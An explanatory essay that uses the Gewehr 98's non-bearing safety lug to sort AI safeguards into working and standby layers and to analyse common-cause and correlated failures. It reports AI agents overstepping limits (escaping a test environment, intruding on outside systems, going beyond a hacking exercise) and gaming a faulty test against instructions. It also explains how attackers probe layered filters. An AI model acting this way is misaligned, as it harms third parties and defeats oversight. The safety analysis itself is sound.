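# Standby safety layers in AI deployments, judged against the third locking lug of the Gewehr 98

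## The third lug of the Gewehr 98 and how it works

The Gewehr 98 is a bolt-action rifle that Paul Mauser designed and the German army adopted in 1898. Its bolt, the steel cylinder that closes the rear of the barrel, has three lugs, short blocks of steel that stick out from its surface. Two lugs at the front hold the bolt shut on every shot. The third, near the rear, normally touches nothing and is there to catch the bolt if the front lugs break.

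Companies that run AI models for the public also back up their safeguards with other safeguards. Some of these act on every request, and others should do nothing until something else has failed. Anyone who has to approve one of these safeguards has reason to ask whether it resembles the third lug, and whether a backup of that kind lowers the risk or mostly adds parts that can fail unnoticed. The rifle is a useful place to start because its backup is a single piece of metal with one function, and the physics is simple enough to work through.

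### Holding the bolt shut

A rifle cartridge is a brass case with powder inside and a bullet in its mouth. The shooter pushes the bolt forward, which slides the cartridge into the chamber at the rear of the barrel, and then turns the bolt handle down. That turn moves the front lugs behind two shoulders inside the receiver, the steel housing that holds the barrel and the bolt. *United States Rifles and Machine Guns* (Colvin and Viall, 1917) describes the same arrangement on the American army's Springfield 1903. According to Shooting Times, the Springfield took its paired front lugs and its rear safety lug from the Mauser.

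When the powder burns, the gas drives the bullet forward and pushes the base of the case backward against the bolt with a force called bolt thrust. Lilja (2015), in *A Look at Bolt Lug Strength*, calculates this force as the gas pressure multiplied by the inside area of the case's base. Colvin and Viall give the Springfield's pressure as about 51,000 pounds per square inch. For a modern .308 cartridge, whose base is the same size as the Springfield's and the Mauser's, Lilja measured an inside diameter of 0.385 inch. That gives an area of 0.116 square inch and, at the Springfield's pressure, a thrust of about 5,900 pounds (26 kilonewtons). The brass can grip the chamber wall and take up to half of this thrust, but Lilja leaves the grip out of the calculation because oil weakens it and a torn case may not grip at all.

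The load is also very brief. In *FE Analysis of Firearm Locking Systems*, Castiglioni (2008), an engineer at the gunmaker Beretta, writes that firing lasts a few milliseconds, during which the parts take sudden pulses of force and strike one another. The locking system has to keep the cartridge case supported throughout.

Two lugs on opposite sides of the bolt share the thrust evenly, so their combined resistance acts along the bolt's centre line, directly against the push of the gas. With a lug on only one side, the resistance would be off-centre and would bend the bolt and the receiver at each shot. Mauser had already made this argument in a US patent of 19 February 1889. The two shoulders in that design passed the recoil to opposite, equally strong sides of the receiver, so that the receiver could not bend and the bolt stayed "absolutely central". He thought this was of the greatest importance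 for accuracy. The argument does not depend on how far forward the lugs sit, and those in the 1889 patent were near the rear of the bolt. Moving them to the front on later rifles had a separate benefit, because the receiver stretched less and the bolt compressed less.

A third lug that carried load on every shot would undo some of this. No lug sits opposite it, so any thrust it took would pull the bolt off centre. It would also be very hard to fit. Lilja estimates that lugs flex only 0.001 to 0.002 inch under load, so a gunsmith would have to match three bearing surfaces at two ends of the bolt to within that distance for all three to share the load. Mauser avoided both problems by leaving a gap. Aircraft designers leave the same kind of gap in some backup parts.

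Many shooters call the third lug a locking lug. But Ludwig Olson, a former technical editor of American Rifleman, writes in the magazine's *A Study Of The Mauser 98* (2023, first published in 1998) that it is a safety lug because it "actually clears the locking shoulder in the receiver". A bolt drawing by Moss (1914), in *Bolt Mechanism*, already labels the safety lug separately from the locking lugs. *Firearm Examiner Training*, a course for forensic examiners, uses the phrase "nonbearing safety lug".

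Sources differ on which part they call the safety lug. American Rifleman's *A Look Back at the Mauser Model 1898 Rifle* (2017) uses the name for the root of the bolt handle, and traces the idea to an 1894 Mauser whose receiver had a shoulder for the handle to strike. The forensic course treats the rear lug and a projection behind the handle as separate parts. Here, "safety lug" means the part Olson describes, the separate lug on the body of the bolt.

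The Krag-Jørgensen, the rifle that the US Army used before the Springfield, shows how much depends on the gap. It has a single front lug and a long guide rib along the bolt. Rifle's *5.56 of 1895 Redux and a Few Krag Factoids* explains that on American Krags a gap separates the rib from the receiver, so the rib is purely a backup that bears load only if the front lug breaks. The root of the bolt handle backs up the rib. On Danish and Norwegian Krags, nearly the same rib bears against the receiver and serves as a second locking lug on every shot, which is why those countries could use more powerful cartridges.

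### The price of the gap

A reply in *Bolt Handles*, a gunsmithing forum thread, gives the clearance at the Mauser's third lug as 0.015 to 0.020 inch (0.38 to 0.51 millimetres). The figure comes from a working gunsmith rather than a Mauser drawing, but it is plausible. It is between eight and twenty times the normal flex of the lugs, enough to keep the third lug clear even after the front lugs have worn a little.

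The drawback is that a bolt which breaks loose gets a running start. Suppose the front lugs vanish and a constant force F pushes the bolt backward. The bolt crosses the gap h, meets the shoulder, and bends the safety lug by a further distance x before it stops. The gas has then done work equal to F(h + x). If the lug behaves like a very stiff spring with stiffness k, it has stored energy of ½kx² at the moment the bolt stops. Let d stand for F/k, the distance that the same force would bend the lug if it pressed on it steadily. Setting the work equal to the stored energy gives

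x = d × (1 + √(1 + 2h/d))

The expression in brackets is the factor by which impact multiplies the steady load. With no gap it equals 2, so a load applied suddenly counts double even when the parts are already touching. Lilja halves his calculated lug strengths for the same reason. With a gap of 0.4 millimetres and a steady deflection of 0.05 millimetres, the top of Lilja's range, the factor is 1 + √17, or about 5.1. Over the range of clearances gunsmiths quote, it runs from 5.0 to 5.6. The force on the lug rises in the same proportion, from 26 kilonewtons to about 135, which is probably more than a lug that size can take without permanent damage.

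A version of this effect may have cracked the front lugs on Krag rifles, at the other end of the bolt. According to Rifle, one explanation for the cracks was excessive headspace, meaning too much room between the cartridge and the bolt. The extra room would have let the case pick up speed and hit the bolt face hard enough to overstress the lug.

A factor of five is an upper bound, though, partly because gas pressure does not stay constant. *Finite Element Analysis (FEA) of a Remington Model 7* simulates a modern hunting rifle using a pressure curve that peaks at 57,400 pounds per square inch and returns to zero about a millisecond after the start. How much this helps depends on when the front lugs break. Under full thrust, a bolt weighing 0.4 kilograms (an assumed figure) would cross the gap in about a tenth of a millisecond, so if the lugs broke at the peak, the pressure would have little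 time to fall before the bolt reached the safety lug. If they broke late, most of the thrust would already be gone.

Tearing a real lug also absorbs energy, which the calculation leaves out by treating the lugs as if they vanished. One shooter, replying to 4570guy in *Krag Rifle Strength* (2012), adds that Mauser and Krag lugs usually shear at a slant, so the stump jams against its seat like a wedge and limits how far the bolt can travel. Over-hardened steel is the exception, because it snaps with little warning and absorbs little energy. Over-hardening is also the best-documented reason that bolts of this family lose their lugs.

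The value of d is also uncertain. Lilja's range describes lugs in general, but the thrust reaches a rear lug through most of the length of the bolt, which shortens under the load. Doubling d to 0.1 millimetres brings the factor down to 4. The lug only needs to stop the bolt to protect the shooter's face, even if it bends badly.

### Whether the lug has ever held

Gunmakers have built millions of rifles on Mauser's 1898 design, but there are very few recorded cases of the safety lug catching a bolt. The closest to a direct case is second-hand. Mark (2003), in *action or ammunition failure*, told a gunsmithing forum about a custom rifle in a local shop, built on a commercial 98 action for a powerful magnum cartridge. Both front lugs had sheared on the third shot of a string, and the safety lug was nearly torn off. If that is right, the safety lug barely held. A forum member who investigates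 gun accidents professionally was very doubtful. The fired case was intact, which he took as a sign that the bolt had never moved, and he had never seen a bolt fail on any Mauser 98. He thought only drastic errors in heat treatment could shear those lugs. The thread ends after Mark offered to post him photographs.

The Springfield has a longer history of failures. In 1913 Captain James Keough was shooting the 900-yard stage of a match at Camp Perry in Ohio when both locking lugs blew off the bolt of his service rifle. He described the accident four years later in the magazine *Arms and the Man*, and a forum member transcribes his account in *Springfield 1903?*. Keough was unhurt, but he had to leave the match and lost his chance of a place on the Palma Team. A teammate had a similar accident the same day that slightly bruised his face.

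Keough, in the passage as transcribed, does not say what stopped his bolt. It may have been the safety lug or the jammed stumps of the front lugs, or the pressure may have died away. His account does not establish that the safety lug worked, because it would read the same if the lug had never come under serious load.

Keough reports that the explanation at the time was that the bolts were too hard or had been burned during case-hardening, the heat treatment that gives steel a hard skin. Brigadier General Fred Phillips replied for the Army in the same magazine, and the forum member transcribes his reply too. Phillips blamed 99 out of 100 such accidents on badly assembled ammunition, greased chambers, or both, but he conceded that a very small percentage of bolts left the factory over-hardened.

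That concession matters for the safety lug because the lug is part of the same bolt. Colvin and Viall describe workers milling the front lugs and the safety lug on a single piece of steel, then case-hardening the whole piece. They warn that the bolt must be neither too soft nor so hard that it is brittle, and report that the armory tested the hardness of a quarter of each batch. Until 1918, according to Rifle, armory workers judged the furnace temperature by experience, without instruments. A worker who overheated a bolt could weaken all three lugs at once. Workers could also overheat the receiver. Dickson attributes the burst receivers on early Springfields to steel that workers had heated until the carbon burned out of it, and a brittle receiver may also lose the shoulder that the safety lug is supposed to strike. Another shooter in the Krag thread describes a similar failure on a British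 Lee-Enfield. The rib at the rear of the bolt stayed whole, but a large piece of the receiver wall broke away and left the rib with nothing to push against.

The best numbers come from Julian Hatcher, an Army ordnance officer who collected reports of Springfield accidents. A member of the same thread counts 68 failures of the action in Hatcher's book, with three lost eyes, six other serious or severe injuries and 27 slight ones. Another member's impression is that the large safety lug kept the bolt inside these rifles when the receivers shattered, and that nobody died. That may be right, but most of the failures on such a list don't test the lug cleanly, because the receiver broke and the front lugs did not. The injuries also show that the lug can stop a bolt but not hot gas or flying steel. Olson describes how Mauser dealt with gas separately, using two vent holes in the bolt and a shield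 at its rear.

Someone has deliberately tested this kind of backup, though on a Krag. The experimenter cut off the front lug, so that only the rib could hold the bolt, and fired increasingly heavy loads until the rifle broke. One forum member estimated that two of the loads reached about 72,000 and 139,000 pounds per square inch, when the usual limit for a Krag is in the low 40,000s. Most of the damage was at the rear of the receiver, where the rib bears. That is an impressive result for a part that normally carries no load, but it comes from one rifle, and the owner of another Krag reported that his front lug cracked at an estimated 28,000 pounds per square inch. The test also left out the most dangerous moment. Someone replying to Charlie S in *Krag bolt strength* notes that the experimenter had removed the lug beforehand, so the rib never had to take over from a lug that was breaking under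 pressure.

A safety lug can be strong enough to hold a bolt, and it may have done so a few times. Nobody has shown how often it works when the front lugs fail, and the most likely cause of their failure can also weaken the safety lug.

### Terms for judging a backup

The *first layer* is the safeguard that people expect to prevent the harm in normal use. On the Gewehr 98 it is the pair of front lugs, and in an AI service it might be the training that leads a model to refuse dangerous requests. A *standby layer* does nothing until the first layer has failed. A *working layer* acts on every shot, flight or request. The first layer is always a working layer, and there can be others alongside it, like the rib on a Danish Krag. Whether a part carries any load in ordinary use is a better guide to which kind it is than its name or shape.

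Standby layers differ in how they are activated. The safety lug is a *passive backup* because the bolt simply moves back until the lug stops it, with no sensor or decision involved. A hospital's emergency generator is a *switched backup* because something has to detect the power cut and start the engine, and the backup can be no more reliable than the mechanism that does this. The change from the first layer to the standby layer is the *handover*. On the rifle, the handover is less than half a millimetre of bolt travel and the impact at the end of it.

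An idle part can also have a *hidden failure*, a fault that goes unnoticed, sometimes for years, until someone needs the part. Every shot tests the front lugs. The Springfield Armory also fired a high-pressure cartridge of about 71,000 pounds per square inch, which its workers called the "blue pill", but even that put no load on the safety lug as long as the front lugs held. Brittle steel is hard to spot from outside. In 1944 the armory was ready to tell the public that its early bolts and receivers were "entirely safe" with standard ammunition unless they were badly worn. Today the Civilian Marksmanship Program, which sells surplus Army rifles, advises against firing any Springfield with an early receiver, according to American Rifleman's *The Model Of 1903 Springfield*.

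A *common cause* is one defect or event that disables several layers at once. An overheated furnace, for example, can disable all three lugs. Other defects affect only one layer. One shooter in the Krag thread remembered reading about Belgian-made Mauser bolts that cracked at the left front lug because the ejector slot had too sharp a corner. The safety lug has no such slot, so it would still have been a sound backup on a bolt with that fault. Two layers can therefore be independent for one kind of failure and not for another.

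Backups can cause trouble even when everything else is working. A *false trip* happens when a safeguard engages though nothing is wrong, such as when a filter blocks a harmless question to a chatbot. *Coupling* means that a change in one part alters how another behaves. For example, some American owners of Krag rifles ground down the front lug until the rib touched the receiver, hoping to gain a second locking lug. The grinding also let the bolt sit further back from the cartridge, so a gunsmith had to refit the barrel to restore the headspace, and on some of the rifles the receiver cracked.

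## Sorting the safety layers of an AI deployment into working and standby

A large AI service in late 2026 has about ten safeguards. Some are part of the AI model, and others belong to the software, staff and procedures around it. Developers call this arrangement defence in depth, meaning that a dangerous request or action has to get past several safeguards before it does harm. The term covers both working safeguards, which are like extra front lugs, and standby safeguards, which are like the safety lug, because both add depth. Telling them apart requires checking what triggers each safeguard, what it depends on, and whether it does anything on an ordinary day.

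### The model and the program around it

A language model only produces output, usually text, so it cannot send an email or move money by itself. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, it writes a request to use a tool, and an ordinary computer program executes the request and returns the result. The model then writes the next request.

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, illustrates the division with a fleet of electric vehicles. When an alert reports that a battery is too hot, the model suggests a cause and proposes to fetch detailed temperature readings, run a simulation and, if the risk is high enough, limit the vehicle's power. The program checks each proposed command against fixed rules and runs the simulation in a sandbox, where mistakes have no outside effect. It sends vehicles only commands that operators can reverse. If any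 check fails, it sends nothing and alerts a person.

A stop placed in the program works whatever the model writes. The model might write that the battery is fine, or not follow an instruction to stop, but its output has no effect on the vehicle until the program executes it. A written instruction to the model to stop on request is much weaker, because it works only if the model follows it.

Stops in the program also have limits. The program can refuse only what its rules cover, so a permitted command sent for a bad purpose will get through. A chatbot's text may itself be harmful, and something has to judge that text before the program can withhold it. An agent that can write and run its own code may also find a route that the program does not control. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of an internal test environment in July 2026 and reached the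 open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later. A developer has no reason to use any stop it has until it knows that its agents are responsible.

### Safeguards that act on ordinary requests

The safeguard most like the front lugs is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. It has no separate parts and depends on the training holding up in situations the developer did not foresee.

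The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a deliberately open internet connection and without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. This left little outside the model to restrain it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes this incident and three similar ones partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

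Classifiers are smaller automated systems, separate from the model, that sort requests and outputs into allowed and flagged. Because they are separate, they can block a request the model would have answered, though they also block some harmless ones. A classifier protects only the channels it is connected to. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap that covered 133 million chats.

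On some services, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, when a classifier flags a request, a less capable fallback model answers in place of the main one. The classifier and the fallback model are better understood as two parts of one working layer. The fallback model waits for a signal, as a standby layer would, but the signal comes routinely and only when the classifier has worked. If the classifier misses a dangerous request, the fallback model never receives it.

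For agents, the program can also check permissions each time the model tries to use a tool. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes written rules that software applies to every attempt. In its hospital example, an agent can open a patient's record only if that patient is assigned to the clinician who made the request.

Developers also search the records of what their models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such search. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had gained access to real systems. In August, staff found a fourth case, dating from January, among transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed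 them, finding the same four cases and no others as serious.

Those transcripts came from tests, training and other internal work rather than from customers, but monitoring customer traffic also cannot prevent the actions it finds. It is a working layer because it examines ordinary activity. Its main value is in triggering other safeguards, and in the January case it took about seven months to do that.

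### Safeguards that wait

Account suspension usually follows a finding by a classifier or monitor. It is routine enforcement if the user's requests were all blocked, but a standby layer if some got through, in which case it will not undo what the user has already obtained.

A person on call is just as hard to classify. Khan and colleagues propose that the program send every high-impact action, such as a change to a patient's treatment, to a human for approval. A clinician who approves each change is a working layer, while one who is called only when an alarm goes off is a standby layer. The rib on Krag rifles was likewise a working part in some countries' rifles and a standby in others.

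Withdrawing an agent's credentials, the keys and passwords that let it into other systems, is more clearly a standby layer. It works without the model's cooperation, but somebody has to know which credentials the agent holds and be able to cancel them. An agent that has copied a password or created a new account may still have access.

Shutdown is also a standby layer. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Perez writes that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass. The shutdown had covered for a faulty working layer for almost three weeks, though it was triggered by a government order rather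 than by a detector in the service. Anthropic disputed the need for the shutdown, saying that the bypass was narrow and that nobody had shown any harm.

Customers who relied on those models had to switch to another model or do the work themselves. A manual fallback, such as a clinic's paper forms and telephone line, makes it easier to choose shutdown because the service can continue without the model. The fallback does not by itself stop an AI system from doing harm.

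Most of these are switched backups. The closest to a passive backup is a hard limit on an agent's spending or number of steps. Nowaczyk includes such limits mainly to prevent runaway loops and control costs. If the operator sets the limit well above what normal jobs need, it leaves a gap like the one at the third lug. An agent that overruns hits the limit without anyone having to work out what went wrong. The program still needs a working counter, and an agent can do a lot of harm in a few cheap steps without reaching the limit.

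| Safeguard | What sets it off | What it depends on | Every request, or waits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model treats a request or step as harmful | Training that holds up in unfamiliar situations | Every request: working |
| Classifiers | A request or output that looks dangerous | Accuracy, and a connection to every channel | Every request: working |
| Fallback model | A flag from a classifier | The classifier, and a second model that is safe enough | Waits for a flag, but in routine use: part of a working layer |
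| Permission checks | An agent's attempt to use a tool | Rules that cover the action, and no way around the program | Every tool use: working |
| Monitoring after the fact | Signs of trouble in the records | Complete records and prompt review | Ordinary activity, but late: working |
| Account suspension | A finding against a user | Classifiers or monitoring, and a way to recognise a returning user | Waits: standby if harmful requests got through |
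| Hard limit on spending or steps | The agent reaches the limit | A counter that the agent cannot change | Waits: standby, nearly passive |
| Withdrawal of credentials | An alarm or a decision | A full list of credentials and the power to cancel them | Waits: switched standby |
| Shutdown | An alarm, a decision or a legal order | Authority to act, and no copies running elsewhere | Waits: switched standby |
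| Person on call | An alarm | Attention, information and the power to intervene | Waits: switched standby, unless the person approves every action |
| Manual service | Loss of the AI service | Trained staff and usable records | Waits: switched standby |

### Extra front lugs

About half the rows in the table are standby layers, but developers mostly point to the working layers when they explain why their models are safe. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the safeguards on the company's internal use of its models into asynchronous monitoring, which examines activity afterwards, and blocking interventions, which can prevent an action. The blocking interventions include sandboxes, blocking classifiers, reviews of proposed code changes and security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. All of these are working layers because they operate in normal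 use. A sandbox confines every run inside it, and a reviewer checks a code change whether or not anything is wrong with it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the public service in similar terms. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he cites the company's "very strong biological safeguards" and says it has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. A safeguard that blocks requests as they arrive is a working layer, like the rifle's front lugs.

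Anthropic's argument relies on standby layers only in its last step, when staff respond to a detected attempt to cause harm. Part of the risk report covers harms that the company could still reverse, caused by misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. Anthropic argues that such a model would probably make several attempts, many of them where the company is monitoring, and that the monitoring would detect at least one. Staff would then be likely to limit the damage, but they cannot begin until a working layer has detected an attempt.

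Extra working layers, the equivalent of extra front lugs, can still be a good choice. They share the load, as the rib on the Danish Krag did, and daily use can expose faults that would stay hidden in an idle layer. But users can probe a working layer as often as they like, since it responds to every request. A developer with five working layers may be very well protected and still have nothing in reserve if someone finds a way past all five.

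### How much load the layers have carried

In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models of July 2026 had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They thought the report fell well short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

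The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. Their reasoning still matters for anyone judging the safeguards, and a simple formula shows why. Write the risk as

risk = a × c × f

where a is how often a model attempts something catastrophic, c is the chance that an attempt would succeed with no safeguards in the way, and f is the chance that every safeguard lets it through. If c is close to zero, nobody should expect a catastrophe, whether f is one in a thousand or one in two. The absence of catastrophes so far is therefore very weak evidence that f is small. Someone who had fired only light cartridges would know equally little about the strength of a rifle's lugs.

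If c rose tenfold, the risk would rise tenfold even if the safeguards worked as well as before. They probably would not, because a more capable model is also likely to be better at evading them.

There are signs that c will not stay low for long. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it judged the advance to be roughly on trend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low for the models of 15 July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

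Safeguards against human misuse have carried more load, because people try to get dangerous help from these models. It is unclear how much more, since Amodei called the attempts that Anthropic blocked "potential" ones, and a blocked request does not show what the user could have done with an answer.

The standby layers are the least documented. Perez collected about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, had two language models classify them, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. These results probably understate how often stops succeed, since a stop that prevented all harm would not appear on a list of harms. Where a stop was possible but absent, Perez also identified what was missing, which for agents was mostly the technical means to stop them.

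## Checking whether the backup would fail together with the first layer

A standby layer matters only when the first layer has failed, so its average reliability can be misleading. A backup that works 99 times in 100 is worthless if the first layer fails only in the one case where the backup also fails. This is a real danger on the Gewehr 98, because its three lugs are one piece of steel with one heat treatment. In an AI deployment, the shared part is usually harder to see. It may be the underlying model or a written list of dangerous topics that both safeguards rely on.

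### What a common cause does to the numbers

Suppose that each of two layers fails with probability p, and that a share β of those failures has a common cause. The remaining failures happen separately. Both layers then fail together with a probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, so the probability that both layers fail is about 0.00108. If the layers were independent, it would be 0.0001. A common cause behind one failure in ten therefore makes joint failure about eleven times as likely, and the backup catches 89% of the first layer's failures instead of 99%.

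Adding a third layer with the same common cause lowers the total only to about 0.00100, because it turns the square in the second term into a cube but doesn't change the first term. Making each layer more reliable doesn't solve the problem either. If p drops to 0.001, independence would give one joint failure in a million, while β = 0.1 gives about one in ten thousand. The shared term remains the larger one until β is about as small as p.

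The best way to estimate β is to run the backup on requests that the first layer has already missed. Out of 300 such requests, the backup would miss about 3 if the layers were independent and about 32 if β were 0.1. This is much quicker than waiting for joint failures in ordinary traffic, but it covers only the weaknesses that testers have found. It also stops working when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

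### Someone who is looking for a way through

The formula treats dangerous requests as if they arrived at random. But people who want to misuse a model choose their requests, drop the ones that fail and reuse the ones that work. They care whether any request gets past both layers and how long it takes to find one. Once somebody publishes such a request, both layers will fail on it nearly every time, even if their average failure rates are low.

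An attacker needs far fewer tries to get past both layers if they can tell which one blocked a request. Suppose that one in 100 variants of a request gets past each layer, and that the layers are independent. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded will need about 10,000 tries. One who can tell which layer blocked the request can find wording that gets past the first layer in about 100 tries, then keep that wording and get past the second in about 100 more, for a total of about 200. The second change will sometimes undo the first, so the real reduction is probably smaller. An operator can remove part of this advantage by returning the same refusal whichever layer acted.

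### Independent programmers with the same mistakes

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The reliability calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test that assumption.

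Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students had the same specification, and their instructors told them not to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

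Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round their numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, whose ambiguities had been removed during earlier use. They warned that their result came from one small problem and might not apply to others.

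Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a particular input. If θ varies from one input to another, the chance that two versions both fail is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts, and the variance can only add to it. For example, if 1% of inputs are hard, half of all versions fail on each hard input, and about one version in 200 fails on each of the others, then a single version fails on about 1% of inputs overall. Two versions fail together on about 0.25% of inputs, 25 times the 0.01% that independence predicts, even though the programmers worked separately. This happens because the first version's failure is evidence that the input is hard, and the second version receives the same input.

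AI coding agents did somewhat better than the students, but their programs still failed together more often than independent programs would. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 48 programs written by agents from several companies in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

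The backup was still worth having. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that a program made alone, and most of the remaining failures came from a block of tests that many programs failed together.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share was below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

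### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's motion and orientation. One served as the first layer, and the other ran on standby as the backup. Both used software written for Ariane 4, a rocket that gained horizontal speed more slowly.

About half a minute into the Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, a value related to the horizontal speed became too large for the 16 bits the software allowed for it. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit hit the same error about a twentieth of a second later, and the flight computer could not switch to the standby. It then read the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

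The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the Ariane programme's engineers were used to planning only for random hardware faults. The second unit was a sensible precaution against those. Copies work well in hardware because physical wear tends to affect separate parts independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this does not carry over to software. A design fault is present in every copy from the beginning. On Ariane 5, β was probably close to zero for a broken component and close to 1 for a programming error, so a single value for the pair would have meant little.

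### Models that give the same wrong answer

Classifiers and many monitors are themselves AI models. If models tend to make the same mistakes, these safeguards will miss much of what they are meant to catch.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve. The 60% is not a value for β, because it covers only the questions that both models got wrong.

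Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade the others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it made the same mistake. It often inflated scores more for models from its own company. That is a reason for caution about Anthropic's search of its own test transcripts, where Claude reviewed the millions of records that a first pass had flagged and found no new serious cases. Claude may well have been right, but if it tends to overlook the same things as the models it was reviewing, its finding is weaker evidence than a similar finding from an unrelated reviewer.

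Using more models as judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to label the relationship between pairs of sentences, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A ρ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that the judges always err together. The measured ρ was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

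Other recent studies had similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, estimates that 21 judge configurations are worth 2.6 independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by a different kind of AI judge.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that turns such correlations into joint failures. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they both accept it with probability

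p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both probabilities are small and equal, ρ and β are nearly interchangeable. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, both layers fail with probability 0.0031, which is about thirty times the probability if they failed independently and about a third of the probability of failure with no backup.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models. With one way of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Joint errors fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. They conclude that choosing a checker by its family targets the less important of the two terms.

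That conclusion depends on how often the models err. The correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors when error rates are near 20%, as in their tests. If each layer fails once in 100 times and ρ is still 0.3, the correlation accounts for about 97% of joint failures, and halving ρ would almost halve them. None of these studies measured safeguards under real attack, so 0.3 is only a plausible starting figure for a safety layer.

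### A failure that spreads

In the cases so far, both layers failed for a reason that was there from the start. One layer's failure can also cause the next layer to fail. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. When agents worked alone, 7% did it anyway.

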